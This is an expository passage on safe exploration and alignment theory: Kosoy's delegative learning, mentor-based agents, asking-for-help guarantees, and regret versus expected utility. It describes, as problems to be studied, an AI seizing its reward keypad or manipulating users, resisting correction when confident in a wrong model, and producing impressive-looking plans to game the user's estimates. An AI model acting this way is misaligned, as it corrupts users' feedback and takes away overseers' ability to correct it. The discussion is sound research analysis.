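Suppose a user enters a score on a keypad, and the system could seize the keypad and enter the maximum forever. If its objective is the number entered, seizing the keypad is the best policy. But if its objective is the user's utility, this is a disaster, because the system can no longer learn from the numbers what the user wants, and the user can no longer use them to correct it. Seizing the keypad is therefore a trap, as is drugging or manipulating the user until they approve of everything.

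Kosoy therefore treats corruption of the user or the reward channel as a special case of the problem of traps, and hopes to deal with it by delegation. An advisor who never seizes the keypad gives the learner evidence that seizing it is unsafe, and the learner avoids actions that the advisor might never take. She suggests treating changes to the system's own code similarly. At first, the system would only propose changes and explain them in ordinary language, and the advisor would decide whether to make them.

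This goes beyond what the 2019 theorem proves, since the theorem assumes that nothing can corrupt the reward function and that the advisor never falls into a trap. Real people, however, sometimes damage their own judgement. Kosoy's agenda proposes allowing for a small rate of corruption under the advisor's policy and limiting how far the system can depart from that policy.

### What people can't demonstrate

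Learning values only by watching people is also difficult because people don't attempt what they can't do. Kosoy gives the example of an offer to play chess against Garry Kasparov, with 100 dollars for the winner. She would refuse because she would almost certainly lose. An AI system that could beat Kasparov couldn't infer from her refusal whether she expected to lose, didn't want the money, or thought there was something wrong with playing chess. This makes it hard to prove that a system will learn someone's preferences from demonstrations and then satisfy them much better than that person could.

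Her proposed remedy, "learning by teaching", uses the fact that people can often recognise a solution that they couldn't have found. It involves two people, an advisor who gives advice and an operator who acts on it. At any moment, the system can choose among three arrangements:

- The advisor advises and the operator acts, while the system watches.
- The system takes the advisor's place and advises the operator.
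- The system takes the operator's place and acts directly.

Suppose the operator has diagrams of two networks and wants to match their points so that the connections coincide. With large networks, this can be too hard for a person. The system can guess several tasks the operator might have in mind and offer a solution to each. The operator can quickly check a proposed matching and will use it if it works. The system then learns what the task was from the solution the operator uses, even though nobody could demonstrate it.

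Some advice might corrupt the operator. Kosoy again proposes that the system learn from the advisor and the operator which advice and actions are safe. As of 2018, no regret bound had been proved for learning by teaching. The method also works best for tasks whose results are easy to check, because if the operator adopts a proposal that merely sounds persuasive, the system learns what persuades the operator.

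### Plans the advisor doesn't understand

The critic asked why anyone should assume there is an advisor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes choose the best one. To judge what is catastrophic in the middle of an AI system's plan, the advisor would have to understand a good deal about how the system makes decisions and what it believes about the world.

Kosoy agreed this was a real problem. An advisor may act sensibly when working alone but not when taking over from the system halfway through a task. Even if the system had behaved as the advisor would have, the advisor wouldn't know the reasoning behind its actions and so couldn't continue the plan.

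She suggested that the advisor keep a diary that records this reasoning as fully as possible. The diary is part of the environment, and the learner assumes that writing in it has no other effects on the world. Since the learner acts only as the advisor might act, it has to keep the diary too, and the advisor can read the entries before taking over.

The critic objected that the system also changes the world around the advisor. If the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor's next action may be dangerous. The system could first write its plans for the reactor in the diary, but the critic considered this essentially transparency, meaning that people can see how the system reaches its decisions. Kosoy agreed, but thought the diary had an advantage because designers wouldn't need a separate technique to add transparency. It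 would follow from delegation and fairly mild assumptions. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the system wouldn't either.

This answers the objection for plans that the advisor could understand from a written explanation. But it limits what the system can do, since a plan that no advisor could understand would never pass the check. Kosoy said the diary still needed a formal analysis.

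Cohen and colleagues point out that people can be useful guides even to dangers they don't understand. They expect that in complex environments, a mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. The mentor might not recognise the danger if asked to approve one. Learning from what people do therefore gives a system some protection that only asking for their approval does not. But this protection disappears once the system has put the mentor in an unfamiliar situation, which was the critic's concern about the reactor.

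Kosoy's advisor must be ready to act at any moment, which is unrealistic if the system makes many decisions per second. The advisor could instead take over for whole intervals, each treated as a single decision, but the number of possible decisions would then grow exponentially with the interval's length. With ten actions per step, a five-step interval allows 100,000 possible decisions.

### Predictions that nobody can test

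The critic raised another objection in response to a strange example from Kosoy, in which an AI system on Earth can't rule out being in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence. The simulation is just like Earth until some crucial moment, and the system's expectations about what happens afterwards lead it to do harm beforehand. Kosoy argued that a delegating learner would hand control to its advisor at exactly the point where the difference between Earth and the simulation mattered. The advisor would behave as people on Earth do, and the learner could then discard the hypothesis that it was in the simulation.

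The critic thought that this gave up on long-term predictions. If two hypotheses make different predictions about tomorrow, the system can wait and see which is right, but it can't easily test predictions about the distant future. Kosoy replied that she wasn't giving up on long-term predictions in general. But because of traps, the system can't settle some questions by testing, and for those it has to rely on what it has learned from the advisor. She agreed that this amounts to relying on human judgement.

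The reply is consistent, but it limits what a regret bound can guarantee. If nobody knows whether a new technology will be harmful in fifty years, the advisor's caution or confidence is only an opinion, and the theorem assumes that the advisor's actions are safe. Kosoy also acknowledged that the attack in the strange example might succeed if the hostile superintelligence can make the simulation look overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. The learner in the 2019 algorithm, for instance, would discard the Earth hypothesis as soon as its probability fell below η.

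### Mentee

Kosoy's theorem requires a finite list of small environments. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers all computable environments but, unlike asymptotic optimality, doesn't force the agent to try everything. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over policies that the mentor might follow. Both have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth. Like Inq, Mentee estimates how much it would learn over stretches of every length m, but with the mentor in control, and it counts what it would learn about the mentor as well as the environment. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor at the next step. When it does not defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

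If Mentee's horizon is bounded, then with probability 1, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. Neither result comes with a rate of convergence. Mentee can also do better than the mentor because it plans for itself. As in the proof for Inq, the agent eventually has almost nothing left to learn, in this case from the mentor. By then, it correctly predicts what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would change its plan if that were better.

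However, the theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in Mentee's present situation. Suppose the mentor knows the right button on the two-button panel and Mentee's prior slightly favours the wrong one. Under Mentee's formula, the probability that it acts on its own at the first step is more than one in five, however much there is to learn. If it does, it presses the wrong button and goes to Hell, where the mentor couldn't do any better, so the theorem still holds. Kosoy's learner would delegate the first step, because its rule depends on whether an action might be unsafe.

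Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. They note that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own beliefs.

They also tested a simplified Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid like the one used to test Inq, but with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and posterior sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of its steps and was slow to return to a rewarding cell after the mentor had led it away. The experiment shows that a weak mentor can be enough when it knows the traps, but the test was small and favoured Mentee, because the mentor had exactly the knowledge that the other learners lacked.

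### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's learner and Mentee both track probabilities for whole models of the world, which is rarely feasible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces these models with a measure of how similar two situations are.

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a list of n numbers describing its situation (the input) and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

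The main assumption, "local generalisation", is that if the agent in situation x does what the mentor would do in a different situation x′, it loses at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. An action that is safe in one situation is therefore nearly as safe in a very similar one.

This isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's questions take up a vanishing share of the rounds, its worst-case regret goes to 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. For the proof, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the right action in each section independently. An agent that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and two actions, and L is 1. A wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000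 on average, but the agent guesses wrong in about half a million rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about four in a million.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. Learning theory has standard measures of this simplicity, based on how many different patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights, which keeps the number of mistakes low. To keep each mistake small, before acting it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if it finds none.

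If n numbers describe the situation, the agent's regret over T rounds is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and it asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, up to constants and logarithms. The total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own risk therefore goes to zero as T grows, which is a much stronger guarantee than the average risk per round going to zero. The rates are reasonable for n = 1, where a million rounds give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, the same number of rounds gives a regret of about 0.5, and the agent asks in about 72 per cent of them. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds.

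The agent doesn't need to know L or which numbers describe the situation, as long as it can measure distances between situations. But the comparison gives the agent and the mentor the same inputs, so it leaves out the loss from an action that leads the agent into a worse situation. The agent also has no aim besides avoiding catastrophe.

### Irreversible worlds without a finite list

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could keep both its regret and the number of questions it asks sublinear in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states, under the same assumptions about similarity and the mentor's policy class. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state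 and each follows its own trajectory. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore has linear regret.

The proof shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs, so to have this guarantee it must act much like the mentor whatever the payoffs are. Roughly, an agent that does so also reaches similar states and collects similar rewards. The guarantee has to be general, because an agent can avoid catastrophe in one particular world without earning high reward there.

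Regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in an n-dimensional state space. Ignoring constants, the average loss per step is about 0.03 after a million steps when n = 1, but takes 10²² steps to fall to 0.1 when n = 10. No guarantee is possible without some assumptions of this kind, which Plaut and colleagues illustrate with a choice between Heaven and Hell much like the one in Kosoy's panel.

The following table compares the four guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

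| Learner | Environments | Benchmark | Regret or shortfall | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative learner (Kosoy) | Finite list of finite Markov decision processes | Informed optimum from the start | (1 − γ)^(1/4), normalised | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) in total |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | All computable environments | Mentor, from the present situation | Goes to zero, no rate | Probability goes to zero, no rate |
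| Catastrophe avoidance (Plaut and colleagues) | Inputs described by n numbers | Mentor, on the same inputs | T^(−1/(2n+1)) in total | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in total |
| Irreversible dynamics (Plaut and colleagues) | Markov decision processes with infinitely many states | Mentor, from the start | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in total | Sublinear in T |

Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε and the loss from non-fatal mistakes. The number of states doesn't appear in it, although the 2025 paper states that the bound grows linearly with that number. The paper correctly states that her method requires a finite list of hypotheses and that her learner can outperform a mediocre advisor. The agents in the two Plaut papers have no guarantee of outperforming such an advisor.

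Those agents come closer in another respect to what Kosoy wanted from regret bounds. They observe no reward, yet their regret is low for every reward function that meets the assumptions, including whichever one represents the user's values. They do this by acting much as the mentor would, so they adopt the mentor's values only as far as the mentor's behaviour reflects them.

### Is a bound on the objective enough?

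Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who wrote a detailed review of Kosoy's programme, doubted that a bound on the objective would indirectly solve the main safety problems. He expected that designers would need to address problems such as reward tampering explicitly, with a specific solution for each. Kosoy instead starts from a general requirement and looks for algorithms that provably meet it, so that the specific problems are solved along the way.

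Corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, is a good test of this disagreement. A regret bound doesn't explicitly require it, but if the user's utility treats losing control of the system as a permanent loss, then resisting correction is a trap, and a learner with low regret will rarely do it. This conclusion assumes that the true hypothesis about the user is on the system's list. If it isn't, the system may become confident in a wrong one and see correction as the user's mistake. People want to be able to correct a system mainly for cases like this, where the designers' assumptions have failed and the bound guarantees nothing. Byrnes's doubt is therefore justified for corrigibility, though it doesn't show that a bound is useless where its assumptions hold.

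Byrnes also saw a problem with assuming that powerful AI systems would be roughly Bayesian. Kosoy replied that deep-learning systems satisfy bounds on Bayesian regret too, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or the rate. If she is right, the theory applies to more systems than it seems to, but without knowing the prior and the rate, a designer can't yet use the bound to tell whether a particular system is safe.

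A commenter on the review observed that Kosoy's schemes require people to behave well in certain ways. He said her method was to solve the whole problem for people with many convenient properties, then remove those properties one at a time. Kosoy agreed. She starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them later. The version with rewards already requires less of the user than the inverse version, and she said that a later scheme, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, has even weaker assumptions.

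Under this scheme, the system should leave things no worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had worked alone. For example, the user and the system share a keyboard and take turns on a long task. At every step, the user reports how likely the task is to succeed or fail within an hour, a day or a month if the system gives no more help. The system learns what the user tends to do and which actions the user later regards as progress. If the user's reported chance of success usually rises soon after a certain action, the system can take that action more often than the user would.

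The user's reports help with a weakness of only limiting how far the system departs from human behaviour. If the system can make an action twice as likely as a person would at every step, then after 20 steps it can make a whole course of action about a million times as likely. The commenter worried that such departures could add up to a system that pursued its own ends through actions that each looked human. He said Kosoy had pointed out that her scheme avoids this because the system relies on the user's estimates of how well things are going. But those estimates have to be well calibrated. If a user reports a 90 per cent chance of success whenever a plan looks impressive, the system will learn to make plans that look impressive.

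## Steering a civilisation by maximising expected utility

An advisor can pass on only what somebody already knows, so a civilisation facing a choice that nobody has ever made has no advisor to ask. It may also get only one try. The critic in the 2018 exchange thought theorists should stop looking for optimality guarantees in such cases and have the agent maximise expected utility under a fixed prior.

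### The proposal

In the two-button panel example, the critic would keep both environments in the prior, as an agent like AIXI does, and give up any guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments. The critic said this would take the problem out of learning theory, and considered that an advantage.

The critic's reason was that asymptotic optimality can apply to bounded optimisation problems but not to steering a civilisation. The exchange contains no definition of "bounded", but an example shows the contrast. A program that chooses headlines for a news site can show each one to a few hundred visitors. A bad headline loses some clicks, and what the program learns from it improves millions of later choices. A civilisation that releases a self-spreading organism into the wild also learns from the result, but a bad result may leave it with no later choices to improve.

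### Thinking without feedback

The proposal reflected the critic's view that people handle dangers they have never met by thinking and not just by learning, and the critic referred Kosoy to a post called "Not just learning". The critic thought that reinforcement-learning theory describes only a fragment of the reasoning in human institutions. Kosoy had compared history to learning in episodes, but even history seemed to the critic to consist of summarising data, building models and communicating across generations.

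*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* makes a related argument at more length against ALBA, a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for building capable AI systems in stages while keeping them aligned with people. It argues that ALBA can reproduce only the abilities a system gains by learning from the world's feedback on each attempt. Object recognition is one such ability, but philosophy isn't, because a person giving feedback on a philosophical argument needs some way of judging it that the feedback doesn't explain. The essay compares a pure learner to an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed, and a reasoner to the entrepreneur, who has to work out how to run it.

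Christiano replied in the comments that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI and therefore more urgent to study. He also thought it posed the harder safety problems. When he tried to analyse the alternatives, such as evolution or explicit reasoning, the learning in them was the part he could not handle.

The argument supports the critic's complaint about trial and error, but it fits the critic's own proposal less well than it seems. An ideal Bayesian agent's probabilities already reflect everything that follows from its evidence, so only a new observation can change them, not further thought. A person who spends a year calculating the climatic effects of a nuclear war, using data already in the library, may end the year with a very different probability of famine. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't account for that change. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*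 acknowledges a need of this kind when it says that a formal analysis of power would require an analysis of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

### An irreversible act

A small example shows how the standards differ when a choice can't be repeated. A civilisation can either carry out a drastic act or refrain. The act has value 0 in the bad world, where it is ruinous, and value 1 in the good world. Refraining has value 0.8 in both worlds and provides no evidence about which one is real. The civilisation assigns probability 0.95 to the bad world and 0.05 to the good world.

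An expected-utility maximiser values the act at 0.05 and refraining at 0.8, so it refrains for as long as it has no new evidence.

Posterior sampling acts whenever it draws the good world, so it has a 5 per cent chance of acting in each epoch. The chance that it has acted by the end of the twentieth epoch is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

A third rule minimises worst-case regret. If the civilisation acts with probability q, its regret is 0.8·q in the bad world and 0.2·(1 − q) in the good one. The worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 0.2, where both are 0.16. This rule doesn't use the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05.

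| Rule | Probability of ever acting | Chance of ruin | Expected value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximisation | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minimax regret, with randomisation | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Posterior sampling, as γ goes to 1 with epochs of fixed length | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The maximiser does best here, but the standard does not require special caution about irreversible acts. The maximiser refrains only because it assigns the good world a prior probability below 0.8. With a prior of 0.85, it would act at once and accept a 15 per cent chance of ruin. The act would be Bayes-optimal even if that prior came from wishful thinking.

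The figure of 0.64 is evidence against using posterior sampling in a world with traps, but not against regret bounds, which don't require posterior sampling. The theorems that support posterior sampling assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, and here it can't. Always refraining has a worst-case regret of 0.2, much lower than that of posterior sampling.

Regret supports acting with probability 0.2 only if one adds the rule that the agent should minimise its worst-case regret, and Kosoy didn't propose that rule. The figure of 0.16 is a lower limit on worst-case regret. No policy has low regret in both worlds, so the pair isn't learnable and no theorem can guarantee vanishing regret. A regret bound of 0.2 would allow any probability of acting from 0 to 0.25.

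The Bayesian regret of refraining, by contrast, is only 0.01. A civilisation that knew its world would get 0.8 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05, or 0.81 on average, while one that refrains gets 0.8. The difference is also the most expected utility it should give up for a perfect test of whether the act is safe.

### Kosoy's replies

In her first reply, Kosoy addressed the critic's version of the example, in which nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of being good. She expected the learner to discard the dangerous hypothesis before acting on it. How much this helps depends on where the evidence against that hypothesis comes from.

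If the bad world is the real one and each epoch of refraining halves the odds of the good world, the sampler has about a 10 per cent chance of ever acting. Half of that risk comes from the first epoch, when there is no evidence yet.

In the example as stated, refraining produces no evidence, since the civilisation receives 0.8 in both worlds. Its regret is 0.2 in the good world and 0 in the bad one, but an agent can't observe its own regret. Kosoy's optimistic prior lowers the weight of worlds in which the agent's policy has high regret. With her parameter β at 10, the good world's weight falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If the sampler used these weights, its chance of acting within twenty epochs would be about 13 per cent instead of 64 per cent. This is an improvement, but it comes from a decision about how to assign beliefs, not from anything the civilisation has found out.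 As with nuclear war, the same formula also has a solution in which the civilisation is almost sure that the act is good.

Kosoy's second reply was that she wanted optimality as γ goes to 1, not as time passes. Under a limit in time, a civilisation fails the standard if it refrains forever in the good world, but meets it if it ruins itself in the bad world. Because it can't tell the worlds apart while it waits, it must eventually act with probability 1 to be asymptotically optimal in both. A limit in γ counts the full 0.8 loss from ruin, so it doesn't force the civilisation to act. But even under this limit, no civilisation can make its regret vanish in both worlds, so Kosoy still has to exclude one of them or assume some safe source of evidence.

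Kosoy also disputed that the critic's proposal lay outside learning theory. As she used the term, it covers algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality, because they perform well in some sense in an environment they don't know at first. The critic replied that this definition was broad enough to include Bayesianism, but suspected that she had a narrower class of algorithms in mind, so part of the dispute was about what "learning theory" means. In the example, an agent is asymptotically Bayes-optimal only if its probability of ever acting early enough to matter goes to zero, so Kosoy's fallback position and the critic's proposal lead to the same choice. They still disagreed about whether a theory of intelligence should demand more than a good average under a prior.

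Kosoy's last reply was that early scientists had to experiment before they could show that their experiments wouldn't destroy the world. She suspected that some optimism is part of what people mean by rationality, and thought that such optimism had a good track record. Sunehag and Hutter had made a similar argument, though their formalism didn't convince her.

The history is a good argument against demanding proof of safety, but expected-utility maximisation doesn't demand it. A civilisation with a utility of 0.8 that could reach 0.81 through an experiment should go ahead if the chance of ruin is below about 1.2 per cent. An experimenter in 1800 with a sensible prior would have put the chance that a battery destroys the world far below that. The early scientists needed a prior that didn't take every simple story of disaster seriously. Kosoy's concern about paranoid priors is therefore the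 stronger part of the reply, and it applies to the choice of prior rather than the decision to maximise.

The critic, who had granted that the right prior is hard to specify, also conceded that learning theory might plausibly help by suggesting which prior to use, or which non-Bayesian algorithm would do well in the real world. But the critic didn't expect the theory to produce an algorithm that anyone would be happy to run for big decisions. The critic claimed only that the alternative, a roughly Bayesian agent, would have "a good chance" of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knows.

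### Regret as a rule for choosing

Statisticians argued about regret and expected utility long before anyone applied either to learning agents. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald studied the rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. In 1951, Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets instead. If everything is lost in some possible world whatever anyone does, every option has the same worst outcome, and Wald's rule ranks them all equally. Savage's rule avoids this defect because no option has any regret in such a world, so that world doesn't affect the comparison. Kosoy's definition of a trap has the same advantage because it leaves out losses that nobody could have avoided.

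Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody takes can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose a coastal city must prepare for a rise in sea level that may be small or large. It can strengthen its dykes or build a barrier, but not mix the two. An engineer then points out that the city could also move inland.

| Option | Value if the rise is small | Value if the rise is large | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three options |
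|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the dykes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Build a barrier | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Move inland | 0 | 0.9 | not available | 0.8 |

With two options, the city strengthens its dykes. Adding the option of moving inland increases the best result after a large rise from 0.6 to 0.9, which doubles the regret of the dykes. The city now builds the barrier instead, although nothing about the dykes or the barrier has changed. An expected-utility maximiser can't behave this way, because the expected value of each option depends only on that option and the probabilities.

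Chernoff's reversal hardly damages regret bounds for learnable classes. If the city could find out with little loss how far the sea would rise, it would take the best option in each case, and its regret would be close to zero whether it had two options or three. The reversal requires regret that can't be removed, so that the agent has to trade regret in one world against regret in another. Irreversible choices made in ignorance create this kind of regret. The objection therefore applies to minimising whatever regret remains in an unlearnable class, but not to proving bounds only for learnable classes.

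The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for public policy since the 2000s. He argues that officials often have no credible basis for a prior, and that it is then reasonable to use a rule that limits how wrong they can be in any possible world. He answers Chernoff that a decision-maker needs to choose well from the options actually available. Whether that choice is consistent with choices from other, hypothetical sets of options matters much less to policymakers than to theorists of rationality.

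One of Manski's standard problems has the same numbers as the irreversible act. An existing treatment has a known average benefit of 0.8, and a new treatment's average benefit is somewhere between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gives the new treatment to a fifth of the patients. This makes sense in medicine because, if the new treatment is useless, four fifths of the patients are unharmed and the ministry learns from the rest which treatment to use next year.

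A civilisation can't carry out a fifth of an irreversible act, so 0.2 becomes the probability of a gamble that risks everyone at once, and nobody learns anything useful from a loss. If the civilisation isn't willing to randomise, its maximum regret is 0.8 for acting and 0.2 for refraining, so refraining is the right choice under both minimax regret and expected utility. Manski's defence supports using regret for policies that a government can try on part of a population, but it gives little support to the randomised version of the rule for choices made only once.

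The rule also relies on an implicit prior. Suppose the civilisation gave the good world a probability of 0.8. Acting and refraining would then have the same expected value, so acting with probability 0.2 would be Bayes-optimal. This is also the prior at which Bayesian regret is highest, at 0.16. A civilisation that follows the rule in effect adopts this prior, even if it has good reason to believe the probability is 0.05.

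### Expected utility without a long run

The familiar long-run argument for maximising expected utility does not apply to a choice that happens only once. Someone who takes thousands of small, independent bets with positive expected value will almost certainly come out ahead. But if the civilisation acts, it gets either 0 or 1, never the average of 0.05.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a different justification in the 1940s, which applies to single choices. They required an agent to rank any two gambles, without its rankings running in a circle. If it prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third must be exactly as good as the second. If it prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when each is mixed in the same proportions with a third gamble. Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation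 of some utility function.

The irreversible act shows why expected utility can guide a choice that is made only once. In this theory, if refraining has a utility of 0.8, the civilisation is indifferent between refraining and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the excellent outcome and a 20 per cent chance of ruin. The act is a gamble on the same two outcomes with only a 5 per cent chance of the excellent one. The civilisation can therefore choose by comparing an 80 per cent chance of the excellent outcome with a 5 per cent chance of it.

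This also makes 0.8 a much stronger assumption than it seemed. A civilisation with this utility would accept a 19 per cent risk of ruin for the excellent outcome. Most people would probably refuse. If they would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, refraining has a utility of 0.999. Expected-utility theory can represent this degree of caution, but somebody has to put it into the utility function.

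Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s that many people break the last condition because they give extra weight to certainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that breaking it can be rational, and that an agent may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across possible worlds as well as about their average. In one version of her theory, the value of a gamble between ruin and the excellent outcome is the square of its chance of success. If 0.8 now measures how good refraining is apart from any attitude to risk, the civilisation should act only when the probability of the good world is above 0.89, instead of 0.8. At a probability of 0.05, it should refrain under either threshold. The difference would matter in closer cases, and giving extra weight to the worst outcome seems most defensible when a whole civilisation faces an irreversible choice.

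A civilisation also makes many one-off choices, and their risks accumulate. Suppose that it goes from 0.8 to 1 through twenty experiments, each worth another 0.01, and that each time it accepts the highest risk of ruin that expected utility allows. No single risk is above 1.3 per cent, but together they come to 20 per cent. The maximiser is consistent, because it would have accepted the same 20 per cent risk to go from 0.8 to 1 in one step. People who judge each experiment separately and ignore risks of about 1 per cent may be surprised by the total.

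Savage extended the theory in 1954 to choices for which nobody has objective probabilities. He derived both a utility function and a prior from conditions on preferences alone. These conditions justify maximising expected utility under some prior, but almost any prior is compatible with them, including one that makes an agent expect Hell whenever it changes its habits.

### Whose utility and whose beliefs

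The critic's proposal assumes a utility function for the agent to maximise, and a civilisation doesn't obviously have one. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* expresses pessimism about letting whoever holds power choose one. It says that power can corrupt people, and that most powerful interests today probably wouldn't choose good ends, mainly because they don't understand such abstract questions well. It adds that, given current philosophical confusion, it is somewhat likely that nobody would.

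Choosing the utility function may be irreversible if the system that maximises it becomes too powerful to correct. Christiano suggested a way around this in his comments on the essay. He said an aligned system needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect however they like, but needn't share the preferences they would have after long reflection. Another commenter doubted that competence could be separated from those preferences, since a system that can't work out what a person would want on reflection lacks one kind of competence and may lack others. Christiano's suggestion still has the advantage of postponing the choice. Under it, the system would no longer maximise one fixed utility function for the whole civilisation, unless that function gave great weight to keeping people in control.

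Disagreement about facts makes the problem harder. Suppose each half of a population is 90 per cent sure that a drastic act would produce the world it wants. Each person gets utility 1 in the world their half wants and 0 in the world the other half wants, while refraining gives everyone 0.8. Everyone therefore expects a utility of 0.9 from acting and votes for it. But in either world, half the people get 1 and half get 0, so the average is 0.5. An agent that maximises average utility would refuse to act, whatever its prior, even though the entire population wants it to.

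The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious unanimity, because people agree on the act only because they disagree about its effects. Most people would probably side with the agent. If so, steering a civilisation by expected utility requires someone to settle the facts first, or to choose a single prior on behalf of people who don't share it, rather than doing whatever everyone expects to benefit from.

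Regret may be useful here. In his 1954 book, Savage discussed a version of his rule for groups whose members agree about utilities but not about probabilities. Each member works out how much expected utility each choice loses compared with their own favourite, and the group picks the choice whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose sceptics give the good world a probability of 0.05 and enthusiasts give it 0.9. If the civilisation refrains, the enthusiasts expect to lose 0.1. If it acts, the sceptics expect to lose 0.75, so under this rule it refrains. Unlike ordinary minimax regret, this rule uses everyone's probabilities, and it doesn't force the group to agree on a prior. But it gives a badly informed group as much influence as any other, and Chernoff's objection applies to it too.

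### Mistakes in the search for the best plan

Even with a utility function and a prior, the agent has to find the best policy, and no real system can be exactly Bayes-optimal. Approximation does little harm in the example, because refraining is right whenever the good world has a probability below 0.8. An estimate of 0.05 could be too low by a factor of nearly sixteen without changing the decision.

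The danger is greater when the agent searches through many plans, because it then tends to pick the ones it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 drastic plans whose true expected values cluster around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.97. An agent that trusts this estimate will carry out the plan and give up the 0.8 it could have had by refraining.

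A careful Bayesian would treat its own estimates as noisy evidence. If it knew both standard deviations, it would correct 0.97 to about 0.34 and refrain. But this correction requires knowing how large its errors usually are. A program that chooses headlines can measure its errors by comparing thousands of predictions with the clicks that followed. A civilisation considering an act for the first time has no such record, and can only guess from how well its predictions about other things have turned out.
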